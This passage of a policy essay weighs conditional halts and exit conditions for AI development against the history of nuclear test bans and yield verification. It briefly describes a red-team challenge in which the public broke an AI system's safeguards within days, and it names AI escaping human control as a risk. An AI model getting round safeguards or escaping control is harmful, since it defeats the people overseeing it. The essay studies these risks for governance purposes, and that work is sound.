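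A partial ban may weaken the demand for a complete one. The 1963 treaty moved testing underground, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban. The arms race continued until the mid-1980s and, according to Summerscales, produced well over 50,000 weapons.

The strategic arms talks of the 1970s give some support to the opposite view. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concedes that the talks did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but credits them with preparing the way for treaties that went further. The 1972 Moscow agreements already anticipated a second round of talks, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* noted while the United States was preparing for it.

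The dates alone can't decide between these views, because a complete test ban might have taken just as long without the 1963 treaty. It would help more to know whether the public and diplomats pressed less hard for a complete ban once the fallout from American and Soviet atmospheric tests had stopped.

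## The case for a halt that ends when stated conditions are met

A government can also ban an activity completely for now and announce what would have to change before it allows the activity again. Supporters think this combines the clarity of a complete ban with the flexibility of a graduated rule. During the halt, nobody has to negotiate a cap or measure how much of the activity takes place. The rule can still respond to new knowledge, because the halt ends once researchers have made the activity safe enough.

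A conditional halt also keeps work stopped when nobody knows whether it is safe. AI companies have tended to promise to stop only once they see a danger they can't control. Sen. Bernie Sanders lists such promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back them up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one commitment to "pause development when necessary" for not spelling out what would trigger the pause. A vague trigger lets work continue, whereas a vague condition for ending a halt keeps work stopped, which supporters regard as the safer mistake when the harm could be irreversible.

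Like a conditional halt, licensing keeps work stopped until somebody approves it. But a licensing body judges each project separately, whereas a conditional halt ends for the whole field at once.

### The superintelligence statement

The best-known AI example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack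 Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the proposal is not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The conditions did not persuade every critic. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the drafters included the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball. Ball's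 reaction makes some sense, though, because adding "until" raises the question of who decides when the conditions are met, while a call never to build superintelligence can stand as a moral declaration.

### Who would decide

The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. In a debate with Ball, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, suggested copying the regulation of medicines. A company would have to show that its system's benefits outweighed its harms, and experts with no financial stake would decide whether it had done so. Tegmark argued that the law would not have to define superintelligence, because it could list the harms that society will not accept and require the company to show that its system is safe.

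Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, and he seems right. Once someone has to judge whether the conditions are met, under a set procedure, the halt starts to look like a review framework with a very high standard. Ball also doubted that anyone could assess a superintelligence without building at least large parts of one in a controlled setting. The law would then have to exempt a group of approved researchers, who would have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept a risk far lower than today's but above zero, so somebody would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

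Scientists may also never agree. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and wants a pause now. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects the most fundamental disagreements about AI to last until it is too late to change course. That is a good reason to stop without waiting for consensus, but it makes requiring consensus before starting again hard to justify, since a halt would also prevent some of the experiments that might settle the disagreements.

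Public support is easier to measure, but the results can be disputed. Hardin reports an American poll in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark summarized this as 95 percent of Americans who "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everybody who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of a race. A company seeking to end a halt could count its supporters just as generously. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. One signatory, in *The perpetual technological cage*, wants a global consensus because everybody would share the risks, while the benefits would go mainly to the United States, China or both.

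Proposals in Congress let politicians or officials decide whether the conditions have been met. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in March, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws meeting a list of demands. These include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and protection against higher electricity bills. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so Congress itself would decide whether its demands had been met. Since Congress can repeal its own laws at any time, the list would bind it only politically. The bill also illustrates a worry Ball had raised in the debate, that groups with something to lose from AI will add conditions, such as no job losses, that have little to do with catastrophe.

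A second proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar outlined in September 2026, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone could check whether the agency had done this, but the agency could meet the condition with weak rules. The 2014 pause on virus research was similarly set to end when a new policy was adopted.

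### How an agreement could end

International agreements offer little guidance on what conditions should end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight arms-control and environmental cases, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies conditions under which it would end altogether. Some had a fixed term, and the texts mostly deal with what happens when a country wants to leave before the parties have achieved their goal.

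This may be partly because the dangers were different. Nobody expects research to make biological weapons safe, so the treaty banning them needs no exit condition. A conditional halt makes sense only if people can solve the problem that led to it. Still, anyone drafting a conditional halt for AI would have no treaty to copy.

Finke imagines an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing used to train AI models, much as Scher and colleagues propose. Governments would ease the agreement by raising the cap, but the same choices arise for a complete halt. Finke proposes four tests for an exit condition:

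- Accuracy: the condition should capture whether governments and developers have adequately dealt with the risks, even when companies try to satisfy only its letter and opponents try to keep the restrictions in place.
- Verifiability: it should be clear when someone has met the condition, with evidence that every member trusts.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out. Without one, it is more likely to break the agreement.
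- Precedent: governments may have more confidence in a condition that has worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. The grades below are qualitative judgements.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
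|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

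An agreement with no exit condition is not necessarily permanent, because general treaty law lets its members end it by unanimous consent. It rates only medium for accuracy because it could continue after the danger had passed. An incident-free record is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and anyone wanting to prolong the restrictions could deliberately cause incidents. A joint global project might end the race between companies, but creating one would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation between governments.

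Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with shocks such as mass unemployment. A council of experts could judge when there had been enough progress, but governments would first have to decide what to ask it. They could ask it to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government might reject the answer because it cared more about unemployment, or because it was more or less cautious than the council. Governments could instead give the council a list of technical problems that researchers must solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

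Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the private test had been the condition for lifting a halt, the halt would have ended even though the defence could be broken within days.

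Finke recommends imposing restrictions at once for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for easing them. The member governments would have to accept these conditions, which would have to address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

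Finke takes as a model the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts binding limits first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

The plan still relies on a fixed term if the talks fail, even though Finke gives fixed terms a low grade for accuracy. A government that wanted to resume AI development could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out.

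### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a country withdraw for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. A country outside the agreement that used to be far behind might acquire enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough for members to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the quickest completed build of a frontier facility took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to act by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers analysed.

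The calculation assumes that members notice the construction site immediately. If they took two months to find it, the outsider could finish two months before they were free of the agreement. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster, and that members might not need such a short period if they could reliably predict or prevent the outsider's growth in computing power. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

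Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. This protects the countries that stay, while Finke's notice period protects the one leaving. A government worried about falling behind would find Finke's clause much easier to accept, but it would also find it much easier to leave the agreement under that clause.

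### Ending too early or never ending

A temporary halt can lapse before anyone has met its conditions, as the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 did when testing resumed without a treaty. A fixed end date makes this more likely, because the halt ends unless governments act to extend it. New START, the 2010 successor to the 1991 arms treaty, came within a month of expiring before the United States and Russia renewed it for five years. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

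A fixed end date also lets developers spend the time before it preparing for a burst of work, as Finke points out. Suppose a halt on large training runs lasts five years, and companies meanwhile buy enough chips to double the size of the largest possible run each year. The first run after the halt could then be 32 times as large as the last one before it. Without the halt, companies would have trained models at the sizes in between, and regulators might have learned something from each. Governments could restrict chip purchases and data centres too, but the agreement would then be harder to enforce. Lobbyists could also time their campaigns to the end date. The five-year and ten-year halts that scientists have proposed for heritable genome editing would face the same difficulty.

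A halt with no fixed end date gives people less to prepare for, but it can become permanent because nobody will certify that it should end. Officials who certify too early might share the blame for a catastrophe, but few people will blame them for a cure that went undiscovered while the halt continued. Scher and colleagues suggest strict conditions for ending a halt, such as a record of several years of solving problems in controlling AI and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Their proposed agreement has no end date, and they argue that five years might not be enough. They think governments should prepare for a long halt, since leaders could later decide that a shorter one was acceptable. But the United States and China would have to agree on that at the same time, because either could veto a change.

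Some people would welcome a permanent halt, including those who think nobody should ever build superintelligence. Everybody else would lose the benefits that the conditions were supposed to preserve. The halt might also not last. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If governments came to believe that nobody could ever meet the conditions, they would have less reason to keep waiting, and the halt could collapse while the original dangers remained.

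## Did the partial test ban lead to a complete one, and has the complete one held?

The partial test ban of 1963 may have helped bring about the complete ban of 1996, or it may have delayed the complete ban by ending the harm that people were protesting. Which reading is right depends partly on whether a complete ban was achievable in 1963 and what had changed by the 1990s.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

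In 1954 an American test of 15 megatons (15,000 kilotons) in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion. One crew member died, and Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that radiation certainly contributed to the death. Fear of fallout turned a test ban into a popular cause around the world.

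The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its nuclear tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, after all three governments had rushed through last tests. The world total for 1958 was 116 tests, more than twice the total for 1957.

The moratorium had no treaty text and no inspectors, yet it lasted nearly three years. France took no part in it and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

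That spring the negotiators came close to replacing the moratorium with a threshold ban. They agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. The leaders still had to decide how many inspections each country would accept and how long the moratorium on small tests would last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have settled both points collapsed.

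The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a Soviet delegate later said Moscow had resumed because the United States was ahead in weapons development and could not be allowed to keep the advantage. President Kennedy, whose military chiefs had already been urging him to resume, ordered underground tests on 5 September. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the collapse of the testing moratorium partly to doubts about verification and to pressure within each country to resume.

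The Soviet Union set off 58 explosions in the atmosphere in the last four months of 1961, compared with 34 in all of 1958, previously its busiest year. In 1962 the three powers carried out 177 tests, more than in any other year. A series as large as the Soviet one in 1961 takes time to prepare, so Soviet engineers probably began preparing while their government was still fully complying with the moratorium.

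### Three inspections against seven

The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating over a complete ban. They disagreed mainly about inspections. Instruments outside a country could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send teams to look at suspicious sites.

The Americans at first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Moscow countered with three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three again, partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister in New York that October, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away thinking Dean would accept two to four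 inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it. Khrushchev may therefore have believed that he was accepting an American offer and that Washington then demanded more inspections.

In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

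When the talks on a complete ban failed, the two sides were four inspection visits a year apart. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, observes that neither side's number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley expects the same kind of argument over how large a secret training run an AI agreement must be able to detect.

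A compromise at five inspections would probably not have been enough for a complete ban. The two sides never agreed on how an inspection would be carried out, and Khrushchev disliked the idea of inspections. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Burr and Montford think opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would have doomed a treaty there. In April 1963 the Chiefs were still calling for an energetic programme of tests "in all environments".

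When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections at all. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests everywhere except underground, which did not require inspectors on anyone's territory. They initialled the text on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

The three governments were therefore not about to sign a complete ban when they agreed to the partial one. The partial treaty could have been a substitute for a complete ban only by making one less likely in later years.

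### What the 1963 treaty stopped

The most convenient yearly count is in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Bergkvist and Ferm (2000), whose *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* is one of its sources, warn that some of their data could be wrong because they come from many places. But Fedchenko's total of 2,058 explosions is only two higher than the total in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which leaves out the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The table below groups Fedchenko's yearly figures by country and environment. "Atmosphere" includes a few underwater tests.

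| Year | US, USSR and UK: atmosphere | US, USSR and UK: underground | France and China: atmosphere | France and China: underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 3 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 | 1 | 3 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 | 1 | 4 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 | 9 | 1 |
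| 1967 | 0 | 59 | 5 | 0 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 | 6 | 0 |

By the end of 1963, the three powers that negotiated the partial test ban had set off 457 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or under water. They have set off none there since, which is among the clearest records of compliance in arms control.

The treaty also substantially reduced fallout, the harm that had made a ban popular. A fully contained underground explosion releases negligible fallout compared with one in the open air, according to the United Nations, although some underground tests leaked. In 2001, American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone.

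The treaty did not reduce testing. The three powers carried out 537 tests in the ten years to the end of 1963 and 566, all underground, in the next ten. About two-thirds of all their tests came after 1963. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine.

Kennedy got a ban on one kind of testing partly by promising to continue the other, as critics of partial bans would predict. The Joint Chiefs approved the treaty only after the White House had accepted their conditions about continued testing. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests.

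Supporters claim two indirect benefits. According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons but calls it an important precedent for later arms control. The museum also cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

France and China refused to sign the partial ban and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them. But France tested only underground after 1974, and China after 1980, though neither had joined the treaty. They may have given in to growing disapproval of atmospheric tests, or learned to get what they needed from underground ones. The same uncertainty applies to the complete ban.

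### Why a complete ban took another 33 years

Fallout had been the public's main reason for opposing tests, and after 1963 the superpowers produced very little of it. A complete ban would then have protected people mainly from future weapons, a more remote danger than radioactive milk. The evidence that public pressure fell for this reason is circumstantial, but the treaty certainly removed the campaign's best argument.

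The armed forces and weapons laboratories still wanted to keep testing, and the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about inspection. In 1974 the two countries settled for the 150-kiloton cap, and three-way talks on a complete ban between 1977 and 1980 produced no treaty. In August 1985 the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing. The United States continued, with 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 and carried out 23 tests that year.

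The Soviet Union stopped testing again in January 1991, and Russia continued the halt. This time other countries followed, France in April 1992 and the United States in October, according to the notes to *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. Britain tested in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests too. The Soviet offer had changed little since 1985, but the Cold War was over, and the United States had much less reason to keep developing new warheads.

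Countries without nuclear weapons gained some bargaining power in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to extend it. Most of these countries had promised in the treaty not to build a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), the members extended the treaty indefinitely on the basis of a commitment to finish negotiating a complete test ban by 1996. Negotiations had started in Geneva in January 1994, but serious progress began with the extension, according to Peace and Health Blog.

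The partial ban did help at this point. The three powers had said in its preamble that they sought to end all nuclear weapon tests "for all time", and the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated those words in 1968. So by 1995 other countries could present a complete ban as a promise the nuclear powers had yet to keep. But 27 years had passed without a complete ban, and the nuclear powers had begun to stop testing before the 1995 conference met. The end of the superpowers' rivalry seems to have mattered much more than the partial treaty, whether the treaty helped or hindered.

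France and China said they needed a few more tests before they could stop for good. France resumed in September 1995 and carried out six. China's last test was on 29 July 1996, eleven days before the final negotiating session closed. India then blocked consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

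Critics of the final text complained that it preserved the nuclear powers' technical lead. The treaty banned all nuclear explosions, but these governments kept what they had learned from some 2,000 tests. They could also still work on weapons through computer simulations and subcritical experiments, which involve nuclear material but no self-sustaining chain reaction.

### Forty-four ratifications

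Forty-four states, all of which had nuclear reactors, must ratify the 1996 treaty, because the drafters wanted to bind every country that might be able to build a bomb. This gives each of the 44 a veto. If each had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.95^44, or about 10 percent. Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a rule that requires so many states to agree is likely to fail even when nearly all of them are willing.

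By 24 September 2026, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 were still missing:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999.
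- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. It remains a signatory.

The rule also gives every holdout an excuse. Even if Pakistan ratified tomorrow, the treaty could not enter into force without eight other countries. Each government would have to face opposition at home for a benefit that depends on its rivals ratifying too. Vladimir Putin presented Russia's withdrawal of its ratification as matching the American position, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force.

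The treaty has some effect even though it has not entered into force. Its international monitoring network operates provisionally, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that money problems now threaten the network. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the five recognised nuclear powers, stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Signatories must avoid such acts, so the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified the treaty, have in effect agreed that they may not test.

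### Testing since 1996

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Fedchenko counts these as ten tests in thirty years, compared with an average of about 39 a year from 1945 to 1996. None of the three had signed the treaty. Nobody has confirmed a test by a signatory, though the United States accuses China and Russia of very small tests, which both deny.

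The moratorium came under its greatest strain in late 2025. At the end of October, President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". As Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, not the Department of War. Some people thought the order meant nuclear explosions, while others thought it meant missile tests. The vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up, but the energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing, the Associated Press reported.

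Neither country is known to have carried out its threat. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, said that the US administration had taken no active steps that year towards resuming explosive tests, but he believed that the White House was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). On 30 September the United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, said that the explosion used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. In early October American officials were pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

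### Did the ban hold, or did nobody need to test?

Of the 44 states named in the treaty, all three that refused to sign have tested since 1996, and none of the 41 that signed is known to have done so. This pattern does not by itself show that the treaty restrained anyone, because governments that expected to test had a good reason not to sign.

The main nuclear powers may have had little use for further tests. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 and the Soviet Union more than 700, and both could use the results in simulations. France and China stopped only after collecting the data they said they needed. Kimball calls further testing by any major nuclear power technically and militarily unnecessary. He offers this as a reason to keep the ban, but if he is right, these countries gave up little by obeying it, and their restraint is weak evidence of what a ban can do when countries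 must give up something they value.

A government might also avoid useful tests because others would then test too. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. On this view the United States benefits from the ban, because China has carried out only 45 tests and would learn more from another one than the United States would. The ban then holds because each government expects the others to refrain from testing only as long as it refrains too. Schelling would have recognised this as a limit that rests on shared expectations and does not require anybody to believe that testing is wrong.

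The 1974 threshold treaty is a reason to doubt that the complete ban has lasted because its limit is zero. The United States and the Soviet Union announced in 1976 that they would respect the treaty's 150-kiloton cap, but neither ratified it until 1990. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty was still stuck in the Senate in the 1980s amid arguments about Soviet cheating. Yet both governments said they were observing the cap throughout those 14 years, which included some of the worst of the Cold War. A limit well above zero can therefore also last without ratification. However, the cap was easier to obey because it still allowed large explosions. The complete ban has also lasted more than twice as long without entering into force.

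Government records could help separate the two explanations. The ban would deserve credit if they showed that weapons designers or generals had asked for a test after 1996 and a leader had refused because of the treaty or the likely reaction abroad. Historians have similar records for the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. They show the Joint Chiefs pressing Kennedy to resume testing while Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, had misgivings and American diplomats at the United Nations warned of the political damage. If the records since 1996 contained no requests for a test, lack of need would be the better explanation.

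Trump justified his order to test by what other countries were supposedly doing and did not mention a fault in American warheads. A lack of technical need would not have removed this political motive, so something else probably stopped him, such as opposition in Congress or fear of the foreign response. The evidence is weaker because it is unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions.

The best evidence that the ban restrains testing would be a signatory that has a strong technical reason to test and still does not. China is the obvious candidate, because it is expanding its arsenal and has a small fraction of the American test data. If its designers needed a warhead that they could not certify with old data and simulations, and China still did not test, that would be stronger evidence than thirty years of American restraint.

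## Is a limit above zero easier to verify than zero?

Anyone checking a nuclear test ban has to detect a signal and decide whether a nuclear explosion caused it. A threshold ban also requires estimating the size of the explosion, so a limit of zero is simpler to check in principle. But a government could break a limit of zero with a test too small for anyone abroad to detect, while instruments all over the world would record an explosion of around 150 kilotons.

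### Where the 150-kiloton limit came from

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They wanted something to announce because a larger agreement on strategic weapons was not ready. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the treaty's limit on explosive yield came out of bargaining within the American government. The head of the US arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets replied, officials in Washington reported that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and the Americans raised their offer.

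Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, so verification was not the reason for choosing the higher one. Its main advantage was that it interfered less with American weapons work. The cap also did not apply until the spring of 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

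### Estimating yield from another continent

An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the Earth. Seismologists record these waves and calculate a magnitude with the formula m = log10(A/T) + B, where A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. They average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the average into yield with a second formula, m = a + b log10(Y), where Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield.

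*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a 150-kiloton test there should have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.1.

American analysts in the 1970s did not have these constants. The Soviet Union had published almost no yields, so they relied on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why this misled them. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the rock beneath the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave strongly. An explosion of the same yield therefore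 has a magnitude about 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

An analyst who ignores this difference is in effect using a = 4.10. The calculation becomes log10(Y) = (6.08 − 4.10) / 0.75, or about 2.64, which gives a yield of roughly 440 kilotons. A small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield because the scale is logarithmic. Here an error of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9.

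| Correction for the rock | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | About 440 kilotons |
| Half (0.175) | About 260 kilotons |
| Full (0.35) | 150 kilotons |

The United States had already seen the problem on its own territory. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The accusations of Soviet cheating

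When the cap took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. The government raised the correction several times over the next decade, but van der Vink and Paine still blame its low value for the charges of "likely" violations that American administrations made between 1981 and 1990.

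Critics of the treaty thought the correction was politically convenient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that tests that appeared to be about 300 kilotons had become legal because the Carter administration changed its assumptions. That suspicion was reasonable as long as nobody had measured a Soviet test on site, though the geological evidence for a correction was strong. The critics also noted that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly about two years into the treaty. If the early tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it, but the Soviet Union may have started well below the limit or moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

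The Office of Technology Assessment examined the charge that the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit and found no good evidence for it. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, though the number depends on the method used. The same method puts about as many American tests above the limit. This is normal when a country tests right up to a limit, because random error in the estimates will put about half of its largest tests slightly above it. Seismologists who applied the full correction estimated that the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons.

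Officials also misdescribed the random error. The government said its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring within the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of measuring above 600. A government planning to cheat could not control the direction of the error, and each further test would make exposure more likely.

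Analysts could also have reduced the random error by using more than one type of wave. Combining three independent measurements, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of e^(ln 2/√3), or about 1.5.

### The experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted a different kind of measurement, made at the test site. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion shortens it faster. The Americans called the system CORRTEX and said it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

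For a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the CORRTEX cable by one metre could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers could match CORRTEX's accuracy once someone had calibrated the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield. Van der Vink directed that study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support for it.

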